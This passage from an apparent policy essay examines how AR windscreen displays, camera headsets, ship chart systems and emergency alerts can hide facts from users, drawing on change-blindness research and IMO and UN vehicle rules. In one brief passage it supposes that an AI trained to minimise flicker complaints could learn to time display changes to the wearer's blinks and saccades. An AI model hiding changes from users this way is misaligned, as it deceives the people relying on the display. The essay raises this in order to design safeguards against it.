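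The surgery experiment by Dixon and colleagues may contain an example. Only 4 of the 32 participants said they had noticed something unusual, but 13 reported the screw, the displaced nerve or both when asked more specific questions. Specific questions can also prompt false memories. The experiment had no group who operated on a cadaver without a screw, so it is hard to tell how many of the later answers were genuine.

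One of the journal's reviewers called the conclusion of Nartker and colleagues modest but important, and linked it to poor methods of collecting reports after the event. For road safety, their conclusion changes how miss rates should be interpreted more than it changes the danger. A driver who doesn't brake still hits the cyclist, even if the driver could guess afterwards that the cyclist was on the right. Similarly, the pilots' slow responses to the blocked runway are evidence of danger, regardless of how much they dimly perceived. Comparisons between displays are also more reliable than absolute rates, because both groups answer the same questions and probably share much the same bias.

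The finding offers designers some hope, because a driver whose visual system has registered the cyclist might need only a small prompt to act, such as a brief dimming of the rest of the display. Designers would need to test the prompt's effect on braking before relying on it.

### A limit on added misses

A bright label can make a driver miss a cyclist on the other side of the windscreen, and the common rule that labels must not cover cyclists does not prevent this. *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving* (Chen, Song and Wang, 2023) found that moving a graphic off a hazard can even make people more likely to miss it. Thirty people watched driving videos in which the display failed to highlight some pedestrians and motorcycles. In the centre of the view, they missed more of the hazards that appeared outside the graphic than of those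 it briefly overlapped, while the reverse was true in the periphery.

A rule could instead limit the misses themselves. For a given unhighlighted hazard, let *m*ₒff be the share of people who miss it with the mediator off, and *m*ₒn the share who miss it with the mediator on. The invariant is then

*m*ₒn − *m*ₒff ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest increase that the regulator will accept. If *δ* is 5 percentage points and 10% of drivers miss a cyclist through a plain windscreen, no more than 15% may miss the same cyclist with the display on. By this standard, the text messages in the on-road experiment would probably fail. On average they raised misses from 2.8% to 8.8%, an increase of 6 points.

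The mediator has to prove that the increase is below the limit. It is not enough for a study to find no significant difference, because a small study will rarely find one. The usual approach is a *non-inferiority test*, which passes the display only if the top of the range of plausible increases is below *δ*. Suppose that the regulator accepts a 5% risk of passing a display whose true increase equals the limit, and wants a display that causes no increase to have a 90% chance of passing. Each person can meet only one truly unexpected hazard, so the test needs separate groups with the mediator on and off. The number of people in each group is roughly

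*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*m*(1 − *m*) / *δ*²,

where *m* is the miss rate with the mediator off. For *m* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.05, this gives 617 people per group, or about 1,230 in total.

| Miss rate with the mediator off | Total participants, limit of 10 points | Limit of 5 points | Limit of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,230 | 7,700 |
| 50% | 860 | 3,430 | 21,400 |

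The figure of 100 is the least trustworthy, because the formula works poorly when each group has only one or two misses. Halving the limit quadruples the number of people needed. None of the display experiments above had more than 73 participants in its main comparison, so they can detect a large increase in misses but can't show that any increase is small. A test with over a thousand people is feasible with driving videos or simple simulators, but very expensive on a real road.

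Testing each driver repeatedly would reduce the number of drivers needed. If each driver met six hazards with the display on and six with it off, about 100 drivers would supply the 617 events per condition that the middle row requires for a 5-point limit. The test would need more drivers if a few of them accounted for most of the misses. But after the first hazard or two, the drivers would be watching for more, so the test would measure something easier than noticing a surprise. A manufacturer could use repeated trials to reject bad designs, then run a large test with one surprise per person on the design it intends to sell.

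The test should also include runs with no hazard, to measure how often people report or brake for something that isn't there. Otherwise, a display could pass by making drivers brake at everything. The participants should have used the display for long enough to trust it, and the recogniser should be as reliable as the one in the product on sale, since reliable cues cause more tunnelling.

A serious objection to the limit is that it could forbid a display that saves lives. Suppose drivers miss 10% of cyclists with the display off. With it on, they miss 4% of highlighted cyclists and 20% of unhighlighted ones, and the recogniser highlights 95% of all cyclists. The overall miss rate is then 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%, less than half the original 10%. The display would still fail a 5-point limit, because the miss rate for unhighlighted cyclists rises by 10 points.

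But if the recogniser keeps failing on the same people, such as riders of unusual bicycles, a rule based only on the overall average would let them face twice the risk so that others could be safer. A regulator could require the overall miss rate to fall and also set a looser limit for unhighlighted hazards, perhaps 10 points in this case. Designers could then try to meet both conditions by using fewer or dimmer highlights.

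A car cannot rerun such a test for every view, but it can check that the current view stays within the tested conditions, such as the number, brightness, speed and text length of the labels. An AI that composes its own layouts would have to stay within those conditions, because the miss rate for any other layout is unknown, even if its labels block nothing from view.

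## Why people fail to notice changes to what they see

A display layout that passes every test of a single view can still mislead a driver when it changes. Suppose a windscreen display outlines a cyclist waiting in a side street, and the outline disappears because the recogniser no longer detects the bicycle. Each view is acceptable on its own, but a driver who doesn't notice that the outline has disappeared will go on assuming the car is tracking the cyclist.

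Psychologists call the failure to notice a change in a scene *change blindness*. Unlike inattentional blindness, it also involves memory, because noticing a change requires some record of how the scene looked before.

### The motion signal

An abrupt change normally produces a brief flicker or movement at one spot. This signal, called a *transient*, draws attention there, so people rarely have to compare the scene with their memory of it. A blink hides the transient. A rapid eye movement, or *saccade*, smears the image across the retina and masks the transient, and a film cut changes everything at once. A gradual change never produces a strong transient.

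In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) measured how much people depend on this signal. They alternated 48 photographs with altered versions in which one object vanished, moved or changed colour. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, with a grey screen for 80 milliseconds between pictures. Ten people, who knew something would change, pressed a key when they spotted the change. Without the grey screens, they took 0.9 seconds on average. With the grey screens, they took 4.7 seconds to find changes to objects that other people had mentioned when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds for objects nobody had mentioned, even though these changes were over 20% larger in area. A few changes took 50 seconds to find.

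Showing each picture for longer barely helped people notice the change, but naming the object beforehand helped a great deal. The flicker had therefore not made the objects hard to see. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in something they are attending to, and that each new view overwrites their visual memory of everything else.

People can miss a change even when the interruption doesn't cover it. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) describes earlier experiments in which small shapes flashed elsewhere in the picture at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windscreen. People still missed many of the changes. A message that pops up just as a cyclist pulls out could have the same effect, so a mediator should hold back new messages while a protected item nearby is changing, which would delay them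 briefly.

Simons and colleagues then removed the interruption and dissolved one photograph into another over 12 seconds. Participants knew something was changing and were looking for it.

| Type of change | Found when instantaneous | Found across a brief grey screen | Found when gradual | Located by guessing from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
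| Object changed colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

People were better at noticing colour changes when they had to rely on memory across a grey screen than when they could watch the change happen. Simons and colleagues suspect that people who are watching expect any change to catch their eye, and so make less effort to memorise the scene. One person in a pilot study gave up watching and shut her eyes until the end, so that she could compare the last frame with her memory of the first.

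The size of the altered area did not predict whether people found the change. Regulators therefore can't write rules only for small alterations and rely on viewers to catch large ones.

### Swapped strangers and moved doors

Change blindness also occurs face to face. *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998) describes an experiment in which a man asked 15 pedestrians on a university campus for directions. Partway through each conversation, two people carrying a door walked between them. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second, the man swapped places with one of the carriers, who had different clothes, a different voice and a slightly different height. Only 7 of the 15 noticed, all of them students of about the experimenters' age. When the same two men repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers, 4 of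 12 students noticed.

Simons and Levin suggest that the students had registered "construction worker" and kept few other details. The groups were small, but one student gave much the same explanation unprompted. If they are right, people are especially likely to miss alterations that leave an object in the same category. For example, a speed-limit sign changed from 30 to 50 is still a speed-limit sign. Xiu lists single-character changes to signs among the manipulations a detector needs to catch, and notes that pixel-difference measures capture such changes in meaning poorly.

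In *Leveraging Change Blindness for Redirection in Virtual Environments* (2011), Suma, Clark and colleagues used change blindness to fit a virtual building with about 220 square metres of floor into a real space of 18 square metres. Each time a person wearing a headset approached a desk in one of 12 virtual offices, the software moved the door behind them to a different wall. The corridor outside then led them back through the same real space. Only one of the 77 participants definitely noticed. Neither a memory task nor widening the view from 48 to 150 degrees measurably affected whether people noticed.

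The participants' explanations are as informative as the numbers. In the first study, a questionnaire told people that things in each room had moved and asked which ones. Those who named anything mostly picked computers, bins and plants that had not moved. One person in the second study decided on reflection that the door had probably moved, but at the time had blamed the oddity on being new to virtual reality. When asked how they had covered so much ground in a small room, many participants had no idea, and others guessed that the software had lengthened their steps. When 40 of them sketched an office, 22 drew the door in its original corner, 14 in the middle of the wall and only one in its final position.

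They had sensed something, however. In the first study, the statement "I felt like I was turning in circles" scored an average of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, well above the decoy statements about things that never happened. So a person can sense that something is wrong without knowing which fact to check.

Nobody in that building needed to know where the door really was, and the trick let them walk freely. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) describes related techniques that rotate the scene as a person walks or shift the apparent position of their hand. These work because vision tends to dominate the other senses and people often don't notice when they conflict. Some reduce fatigue or improve posture, so banning every unnoticed change would forbid useful ones.

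The same failure to notice is dangerous when the changed fact matters. *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving application that, through malice or by mistake, displays the wrong signal over a traffic sign and makes the driver brake hard. A rule also should not treat hiding a fact as less serious than altering it. *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues, 2025) tested four manipulative designs and found that hiding information affected users about as much as manipulating their emotions and senses.

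### "The user would notice"

People tend to overestimate how well they would notice such alterations, so users' complaints may not be an adequate substitute for a rule. Levin and colleagues (2000) described changes made in a film, showed people stills from it, and asked whether they would notice the changes. According to Verywell Mind's *Why Change Blindness Happens to Us*, 83% predicted that they would, whereas 11% of the people in the original film experiments had noticed.

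People also misjudge what affects their ability to notice changes. *Change blindness blindness* reports that participants missed more changes when they weren't looking for any, especially in complex scenes, but predicted that they would do equally well either way. Someone wearing a headset to cook or commute isn't looking for changes, so this prediction is likely to be wrong when a developer would rely on it.

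Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, asked students to watch aircraft on a naval display and report threatening changes. Students without any aid correctly identified 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after the task. Outside a laboratory, people who miss an alteration usually never find out, so they have no reason to become less confident.

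A safety case therefore can't rely on users to notice a given alteration unless someone has measured how often they do. Surveys can't replace that measurement, and an absence of complaints is weak evidence because people don't complain about alterations they don't notice.

### Changes timed to the eyes

A headset that tracks the wearer's eyes can detect when the wearer is least able to see a change. *Blink-Suppressed Hand Redirection* (Zenner, Regitz and Krüger, 2021) lists virtual-reality research that hid changes during blinks, during saccades (rapid eye movements), or in parts of the view the person was not attending to. People blink roughly fifteen times a minute and make about three saccades a second, so opportunities to hide a change are frequent.

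There are innocent reasons to do this, such as saving computing power or sparing the wearer a distracting flicker. An AI trained to minimise complaints about flicker could also learn to time its changes this way without anyone intending to deceive.

A simple rule would forbid any change to a protected item during a blink or saccade. But a real traffic light can turn red while the driver blinks, and the display must show the red light at once. A better rule would forbid the mediator to use eye data in deciding what to show about protected facts, or when. Let *g* stand for the eye-tracking data, let *w* now cover the recent history of the scene, and let *M*ₖ be the part of the view that shows protected facts. The invariant is then

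*M*ₖ(*w*, *r*, *g*) = *M*ₖ(*w*, *r*, *g*′) for every *g* and *g*′.

Computer security researchers call this kind of condition *noninterference*. Engineers can test for it by running the same recorded scene through the mediator with different eye recordings and checking that the protected parts come out the same.

As written, the rule would also stop a car from brightening the outline of a cyclist the driver hasn't looked at yet. A regulator could allow systems to use eye data to make a protected fact easier to see or to show it sooner, but still forbid using the data to dim, remove or delay that fact.

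Inspectors who have only a product's logs could check whether it makes changes unusually often while the wearer's eyes are closed or moving. Suppose the eyes are closed or moving 10% of the time, and the log lists 200 changes. If the timing of the changes is unrelated to the eyes, about 20 should fall in those moments, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. Sixty would be far more than chance would explain. Inspectors would also have to account for people blinking or looking away in response to changes.

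None of this would have caught Suma and colleagues' moving doors, because their software did not track anyone's eyes. It kept people facing away from the door by switching on a computer screen on the desk as they approached. Where a real door exists, this case is covered by the more basic invariant that the view must show the door unaltered, which forbids moving it in the view when it hasn't moved in the world.

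### Testing the remedies

If people can't be relied on to spot changes, the mediator can point them out. Cutting clutter alone won't be enough. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues tested a combat display with only eight objects of interest (*Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, 2004). On nearly a third of trials, participants needed two or more attempts to identify the one that had changed. On 15% of trials they made three wrong choices, after which they did no better than guessing.

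*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared several aids. Thirty-five members of the public watched a map of about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude. Each 15-minute session contained about 36 such changes, and the screen went blank five times, for either 30 seconds or two minutes. The detection rates below come from Smallman and St. John's account of the same experiment.

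| Aid | How it worked | Changes found | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Showed the current situation only | About 60% | 17 seconds to report a change while watching, 23 after a gap |
| Replay | Replayed the gap at 20 times normal speed | About 60% | Slower than no aid |
| Replay with markers | Added red triangles to changed aircraft during the replay | Nearly 80% | More misses than with lasting markers |
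| Lasting markers | Kept the triangles up until the person reported the change | Few misses | More errors about what had changed than with any other aid |
| Linked log | Listed each change in a table, and highlighted the aircraft when the person selected a row | 100% | Fewest errors, and 57% faster than no aid |

Replay failed because people found the changes just as hard to see the second time. They still used it about thirty times a session and did not use it less as the experiment went on. St. John and colleagues report that, in their experience, many human-factors professionals also expect replay to work.

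In the flicker experiments, people found changes in under a second when the original and altered pictures alternated with no gap. This suggests a better version for camera headsets: a button that switches directly between the raw and mediated versions of one frozen moment. Most differences should then be easy to notice, as long as the software doesn't insert a fade or a black frame. The wearer would lose the live view while checking, so nobody should use it while driving.

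Markers showed people where to look but not what had happened, and people often guessed wrongly. Markers also create clutter. In an earlier experiment that Smallman and St. John review, adding red circles around changed aircraft brought no further improvement over a plain text log. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people took 29% longer to find critical changes with the circles than with the linked log.

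A mediator that sharpens the whole picture alters every pixel, so marking every alteration would cover the scene with marks. It is more practical to mark only alterations that could affect what someone does. But selective marking encourages people to treat everything unmarked as genuine, so an alteration the mediator wrongly leaves unmarked may do more harm than it would if nothing were marked.

The linked log did best, but it suits someone at a desk, since a driver would have to look away from the road to read it. St. John and Smallman recommend quiet notices, such as a soft sound or a short summary at the edge of the display, with details on request. But they also found that when people supervising a simulated mission came back from an interruption, showing new messages on the map immediately worked better than making them ask.

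The log was also complete because the simulation had information about every change. A real car doesn't detect every cyclist, but it does have exact information about its own actions, including when it drops an outline or begins painting over an object, so it can announce these without relying on the recogniser. A short tone when the display stops tracking a cyclist would prevent the mistake described at the start of this section. But if tracking drops out every few seconds in heavy traffic, drivers will soon learn to ignore the tone.

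Limiting the speed of change can backfire by pushing designers towards gradual changes, which people find hardest to see. In the experiment by Simons and colleagues, a chimney faded from a photograph over 144 frames, or about 0.7% per frame. A rule that no object may change by more than 1% between frames would permit this. The software should instead compare each frame with the actual scene, so that small changes can't add up to a large one.

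A rule could also require the display to update in one visible step when a protected fact changes. This may not raise detection much on a busy screen. Rodriguez, Jantzi and Smith, in *Change blindness*, had people monitor a military map on which icons moved either 17.5 millimetres at once or in ten steps of 1.75 millimetres. People were no more likely to detect the single large moves than the ten-step ones, but they responded faster when they did. Sudden updates also pull attention away from everything else, so designers should reserve them for protected facts and let the rest of the display fade in and out.

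### From laboratory changes to ones that matter

Many of these experiments altered things that nobody needed, such as a chimney or a railing. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness*, note that people more readily detect changes to objects that are visually distinctive or central to a scene's meaning. A driver who is already watching a cyclist would probably notice if the cyclist vanished. But Simons and Ambinder add that attention may not be enough, since some pedestrians missed the change in a man they were looking at and talking to.

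The aircraft studies come closer to what a regulator needs, because the participants' only task was to spot changes. People without an aid missed 30% of significant changes while they were watching and as many as 48% of those during interruptions. But they were members of the public with about fifteen minutes of practice, and they had to track dozens of similar symbols. Trained operators would probably miss fewer changes. Ordinary users of a mediator might miss more, because they are busy with something else and have no reason to suspect a change.

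Even an accurate miss rate is only part of the risk. The number of people whom an alteration misleads in a way that matters is roughly

alterations to protected facts × share that people miss × share of those that affect what someone does.

These experiments estimate the share of alterations that users miss. If a mediator wrongly alters a protected fact 1,000 times a year across all its users, and they miss 40% of the alterations and act on 10% of those they miss, the expected number of wrong actions is 40 a year. With ten such alterations a year, it is 0.4. Manufacturers could estimate the number of wrongful alterations by comparing samples of raw and displayed video. To estimate how many missed alterations users act on, researchers would have to follow people for long enough as they use mediators for their own work and travel.

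## Displays that already have content no one may remove

Shipping regulators decided long ago which facts a display must never hide. The bridge of a modern ship has an *electronic chart display and information system*, or ECDIS, which draws official chart data on a screen, plots the ship's position and raises alarms near dangers. ECDIS mediates perception because its software selects what the officer sees from a much larger store of data. A driver who switches off a windscreen display can still see the road, but an officer who switches off ECDIS cannot see a rock six metres underwater. The sensible standard for judging ECDIS is therefore the paper chart it replaced.

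### The chart's three layers

The rules come from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), also known as resolution MSC.530(106), divides chart content into three layers. The innermost is the *display base*, which nobody can remove from the screen. It has seven items:

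1. the coastline at high water
2. the ship's safety contour, a depth line that separates safe water from water too shallow for this ship
3. isolated underwater dangers that are shallower than the safety contour and lie in water the contour marks as safe
4. other isolated dangers in that safe water, such as fixed structures and overhead wires
5. the scale, range and north arrow
6. the units of depth and height
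7. the display mode

The *standard display* adds buoys, beacons, channel boundaries, conspicuous landmarks, prohibited areas, shipping lanes, ferry routes and a few other categories. The officer can remove these, but a single action must bring them all back at any time. Everything else appears on demand, including individual depth soundings, submarine cables, place names and the date of the chart edition. For some information, such as cautionary notes, the standard display shows only that it exists, and the officer has to call up the details.

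The first four items of the display base describe the sea and what stands in it. The other three describe the picture itself, and without them the officer could misread the rest. For example, a ship that needs eight metres of water can pass over a depth marked "10" if the unit is metres, but would run aground if the unit is feet. A list of protected facts for a headset would need similar entries, such as whether the picture is magnified and how old it is.

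### A danger list that depends on a setting

The display base protects certain kinds of danger from removal, and the safety contour determines which rocks and wrecks count as dangers. The officer sets the contour's depth to suit the ship, and the system uses 30 metres if the officer doesn't choose one. If the chart has no line at the chosen depth, the system uses the next deeper one and indicates that it has done so.

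Suppose a ship needs 13 metres of water and the chart has depth lines at 10, 20 and 30 metres. The system uses the 20-metre line as the limit of safe water, so it marks a channel 17 metres deep as unsafe, although the ship can use it. The display base includes underwater dangers only if they lie in water marked as safe, so a wreck nine metres below the surface of this channel is not compulsory content, even though the ship could hit it. The officer would have to choose to display the wreck or rely on an alert, and alerts about individual dangers also depend on the officer's settings.

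Other mediators could have the same problem. If a car's display had to show every pedestrian "outside the pavement area", an error in the pavement boundary would remove people from the protected list. A regulator who defines protected facts by a threshold should therefore check what happens to items that don't meet it.

### Why the core is not enough

IMO states that the display base is "not intended to be sufficient for safe navigation". An officer who used nothing else would see the coast and many of the rocks, but could still enter a prohibited area, leave a marked channel or sail the wrong way along a shipping lane. The display base also leaves out other ships, the closest equivalent at sea to an approaching cyclist. Radar pictures and the positions that ships broadcast by radio are optional overlays, which the officer must be able to remove with one action.

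The standard has two minimums. The display base is the least that the screen can show, and the standard display is the least that an officer is supposed to use when planning or following a route. Clutter is a good reason not to make the whole standard display irremovable, because in a busy harbour, lanes and restricted areas could hide the few symbols an officer needs at that moment.

The gap between the two minimums is risky because people may assume that a regulator would have protected anything essential, and so treat whatever remains on a stripped-down screen as enough. The supporting rules exist partly to guard against this mistake.

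### The supporting rules

If someone removes any category of the standard display, the screen must permanently indicate that the display is customised, and it must list the missing categories on request. Without this notice, water with no buoys looks the same as water where the buoys are hidden. The notice is particularly useful to an officer who has just taken over the watch and did not choose the settings. It also matters after a power failure, when the system restarts with the last selected settings and hidden categories stay hidden.

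Zooming can hide things too. Charts of the same water exist at different scales, and the software leaves out some details when the officer zooms out. The system must indicate when it enlarges the picture beyond the scale of the data, when a more detailed chart covers the ship's position, and when it has dropped information at that position because of the scale. The last two indications apply only to the ship's current position, so an officer who inspects tomorrow's route on a coarse chart may get neither.

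A ship's electronic chart system must calculate its alerts about shallow water and prohibited areas from the most detailed data it holds for that area, even when the screen shows a coarser chart. The coarser chart can mislead the officer, but it does not affect the alerts. Designers of other perception-mediating systems could do the same by running hazard checks on the raw sensor data instead of the edited view.

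No one should be able to alter the official chart data in the system, and the display should not degrade its content. Anything from another source, including corrections that the crew type in, must look different from the official data. An inspector can then compare the screen with the official data. Most mediators have no reference as good. A camera headset, for example, would have to keep its raw video, and even that may be missing a cyclist whom the camera failed to capture.

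The system must also keep a record that nobody can change, covering at least the previous 12 hours. Every minute, it stores the ship's position, heading and speed, the chart data in use, and any changes to the safety contour and alert settings. An investigator can then tell whether someone switched off an alarm before an accident or the alarm failed to sound.

Finally, a ship needs an independent backup that can take over in a critical situation and last for the rest of the voyage. If the backup is electronic, it must be able to show at least the equivalent of the standard display, which includes much more than the content no one may remove. In a car, the windscreen is the backup. A camera headset has no backup unless the wearer can take it off quickly and safely, which is hard for someone on a ladder or halfway across a road.

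### Ships that ran onto charted dangers

In September 2013, the chemical tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank, a charted sandbank in the Dover Strait. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that an inexperienced junior officer had planned a route over the bank and that the master had not checked it. The officer on watch followed the route on the ship's electronic chart display (ECDIS), but the chart scale and safety settings were unsuitable and the audible alarm did not work. The crew saw the navigational marks on the bank but did not act on them, and the officer on watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

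The bulk carrier *Muros* ran onto Haisborough Sand, off the coast of Norfolk, in December 2016. According to the same investigators, the second officer had revised the route less than three hours earlier. She checked it by eye on a small-scale chart, which did not reveal the danger. The system's automatic route check produced warnings, but she ignored them. Alarms that might have alerted her later were disabled, and the investigators thought she might have been falling asleep at times.

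The electronic charts contained both sandbanks. The older standards in force at the time also had a display base, so neither accident was caused by regulators forgetting to protect the relevant facts. The *Muros* accident shows that a rule about screen content can do little for someone who checks a route at the wrong scale, and no such rule can help someone who is asleep. An alarm could have helped, but none sounded on either ship.

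Two accidents cannot show how often the rules work, because accident reports cover only voyages that went wrong. A study of everyday use is more informative. DMAIB, Denmark's maritime accident investigation board, and its British counterpart interviewed officers on many kinds of ship and watched them work. The officers regarded the continuous display of the ship's position as the system's biggest contribution to safety, and most were satisfied with their equipment. Their most common annoyance was the number of alerts.

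Alerts become more frequent in narrow waters, where hazards are close and the crew are already looking out of the window. Some dangers trigger alerts whatever the settings, and planners complained that the charts had too few depth lines to define safe water properly. Crews responded by disabling or silencing the alerts, or by accepting them without investigating the cause. In a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners, quoted by DMAIB, 45% of all respondents and 60% of third officers agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

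The habit of disabling alarms is most dangerous in quieter water, where a single officer may be on watch and paying less attention to navigation. Alarms are rarer there and more likely to matter, but a crew that disabled them in the harbour may not turn them back on. The 2022 standard lets an officer switch off the safety-contour alarm as long as the display permanently shows that it is off. That would help an officer who looks at the screen, but it would not wake one who has fallen asleep.

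Permanent content can also be useless. DMAIB's example is the ship's latitude and longitude, which the route-monitoring page always displays. Officers hardly ever used the figures and could get them from the cursor, but could not remove them. The coordinates are not among the seven items of the display base, which shows that compulsory content can extend beyond the official list. One cruise-ship officer complained that data took up half of the screen and wanted it cut to a tenth. A regulator could reduce this problem by reviewing each compulsory item every few years and dropping those that people neither look at nor need in an emergency.

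Being able to adjust the display helped officers less than one might expect, because complicated menus, limited knowledge of the system and company instructions that prescribed the settings discouraged them from changing it. Standard settings helped some crews work consistently, but they did not suit every stretch of water. For consumer products, where people get no training, the factory settings probably matter more than the range of options.

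Satellite positioning is usually right, so checking it by hand seldom revealed an error, and some officers considered the procedure counterproductive. They were much more positive about laying the radar picture over the chart, which shows at a glance whether the two coastlines match. People seem more willing to keep up an independent check that takes no extra work, even if it almost never finds anything.

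### What a windscreen display may show

Car regulators have mostly worried about displays that show too much. UN Regulation No. 176 covers *field of vision assistants*, systems that display information on a vehicle's windows to help the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *FVA* (2024), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records that 39 parties voted for it and none against in November 2024, and that it came into force on 23 June 2025. The regulation applies to cars, vans, buses and lorries. It replaces the rules for cars and vans introduced by Regulation No. 125, which covers the driver's forward view.

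The forerunner's approach is clear from 国土交通省's *視界アシスタント（FVA）情報に関する要件について（UN-R125）* (2022), a summary by Japan's transport ministry. To keep obstruction of the driver's view to a minimum, the rules limited driving-related content to four kinds:

- warnings about dangerous traffic situations, such as oncoming vehicles during a turn
- warnings about vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists
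- information for keeping a safe distance from the surroundings, including changes in the speed limit and help with changing lanes
- relevant traffic information, such as navigation directions and alerts about pedestrian crossings

Unrelated content could appear until the driver released the parking gear and brake, or in a defined area at the bottom of the windscreen. The driver also had to be able to adjust the brightness and switch the display off easily.

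Unlike the chart's list, which specifies what must be on the screen, this one only specifies what is permitted. A display that shows nothing complies with it, and so does one that shows a turn arrow but omits the permitted warning about the cyclist. The list also doesn't limit the amount of each kind of content. An AI could fill the glass with street names and lane advice, all of it related to driving, and make the cyclist harder to find.

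An off switch makes sense for a windscreen display because the driver can still see the road without it. A camera headset is more like the ship's chart, and applying the windscreen rule to it would let wearers turn everything off and leave them with a black screen. The equivalent for a headset is a control that switches to unedited video.

The limits of the rule are still being drafted. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts from Finland, France, Germany and Sweden supported a cautious approach in 2023 to content unrelated to driving. A 2026 proposal on the same site, *UN R176*, would lift the requirements while the vehicle is parked or an automated system is driving. That would allow films on the windscreen, which Mercedes-Benz is testing. It would also make the handover important, because a driver who takes the wheel just after a film ends has had no time to spot any cyclists.

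### How the car rules measure obstruction

UNECE's *UN-Regelung Nr. 125* (2025), the German text of the current Regulation No. 125, defines an obstruction as an object or disturbance in the field of view that impairs the perception of light coming through the glass. The definition excludes stray light, such as reflections from inside the car and glare from the sun. Information from a field of vision assistant may appear over the part of the windscreen that has to be transparent, provided it meets Regulation No. 176. Regulation No. 125 limits obstructions to 20% of the area of a strip low in the driver's view, and any opaque pixels in the display, as Regulation No. 176 defines them, count towards that limit.

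The strip is easy to picture with some geometry. It lies between 1 and 4 degrees below the horizontal, and inspectors measure it on an upright rectangle 1.5 metres in front of a reference eye point. Its height is

1,500 × (tan 4° − tan 1°) ≈ 79 millimetres,

and it is about three metres wide. A block 60 centimetres wide that fills the full height of the strip would use up the whole 20%.

Suppose the reference eye point is 1.15 metres above a level road. The strip then covers the road surface from about 16 to 66 metres ahead. At 40 metres, the 60-centimetre block hides a region 16 metres wide and 45 centimetres high, so the driver can't see a cyclist's wheels but can see the rider. At 20 metres, it hides everything up to a height of 80 centimetres, so only the top 30 centimetres of a child 1.1 metres tall would be visible.

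This is the worst arrangement that the 20% figure alone permits, and other rules may prevent a display from producing it. Still, it shows the weakness of any limit on total area, because the same 20% spread across thin lines would leave the child easy to see. A limit on the share of each person or vehicle that is covered would distinguish between these cases, but to apply it on the road, software would first have to recognise the person or vehicle, which an area limit does not require.

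The regulation also tolerates some complete blind spots. Each front roof pillar may block an angle of up to 6 degrees, which is about four metres across at a distance of 40 metres, enough to hide a bicycle. If a car and a cyclist are moving steadily on a collision course, the cyclist stays at the same angle from the driver and can remain behind the pillar until shortly before they collide. The unmediated view is therefore a lower standard than it sounds. A display that drew the hidden cyclist on the pillar would be better than the plain car, but its maker would get no credit for this under a rule written only to prevent obstruction.

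The regulation has a different test for vehicles with a high driving position. Inspectors place a cylinder 1.2 metres tall and 30 centimetres across, roughly the size of a young child, in a zone about two metres in front of the vehicle. Wherever it stands in that zone, it must be at least partly visible from the reference eye point, except in blind spots caused by the pillars, wipers or steering wheel. Partial visibility is a weak requirement, but the method would suit mediators. A test laboratory could put standard figures of children and cyclists at thousands of positions in recorded scenes and measure how much of each figure the display leaves uncovered. The laboratory would know where each figure was, so it could do this without relying on the product's recogniser.

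### Alerts that phone users cannot refuse

Emergency alerts are compulsory in another way, because the rule protects a class of message. American phone users can turn off most government alerts, but not national ones, which only the president or the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency may issue. Canadian phone users had no way to opt out when their country's system sent one of the best-known false alarms.

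On the morning of 12 January 2020, a duty officer at Ontario's emergency operations centre meant to test the alert system but instead sent phones across the province a real alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station. There was no incident, but 108 minutes passed before a second alert cancelled the first, partly because staff were unsure how to issue a correction. Within days, people had placed more than 32,000 orders for the iodine tablets that protect the thyroid from radiation, compared with one or two hundred in a normal month.

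The alert system followed its rule: an authorised sender issued a message, and the phones displayed it. Under a rule of this kind, the system checks where a message came from but cannot check whether it is true. An AI that summarises notifications should probably follow the same rule and pass on official alerts word for word, because if it suppressed alerts it considered false, it would eventually suppress a real one. Corrections then need the same protection as the original alerts, or the AI could display a false alarm prominently and bury the correction among other messages. The sender should also have a correction ready before issuing any alert.

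A compulsory alert can do harm even when it is true. Some people who live with an abusive partner keep a hidden phone, and a loud alert could reveal it. Britain lets users switch off emergency alerts, and its government publishes instructions for people in this position. The case for allowing this exception is strong, because the person switching off the alerts knows about a danger that the sender cannot see.

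### Four forms of rule

Display rules for ships, cars and phones include four types that a regulator could reuse. To compare them, let *C*(*v*) be the set of items that view *v* displays, *K* the compulsory items, *A* the permitted items and *S* the standard set that people are expected to work with.

| Form | Condition | Existing example | How a view can comply and still fail the person |
|---|---|---|---|
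| Compulsory content | *K* ⊆ *C*(*v*) | Display base of the ship's chart; national phone alerts | The item is on the screen, but lost in clutter or ignored |
| Permitted content | *C*(*v*) ⊆ *A* | The four kinds of driving information on a windscreen | The view leaves out the cyclist, or shows too many permitted items |
| Removal with a standing notice | If part of *S* is missing from *C*(*v*), then *C*(*v*) includes a notice | Chart categories that an officer has hidden | The person has stopped noticing the notice |
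| One-action return | From any state, one action produces a view with *S* ⊆ *C*(*v*) | Restoring the standard display | The person doesn't think of asking, or has no time |

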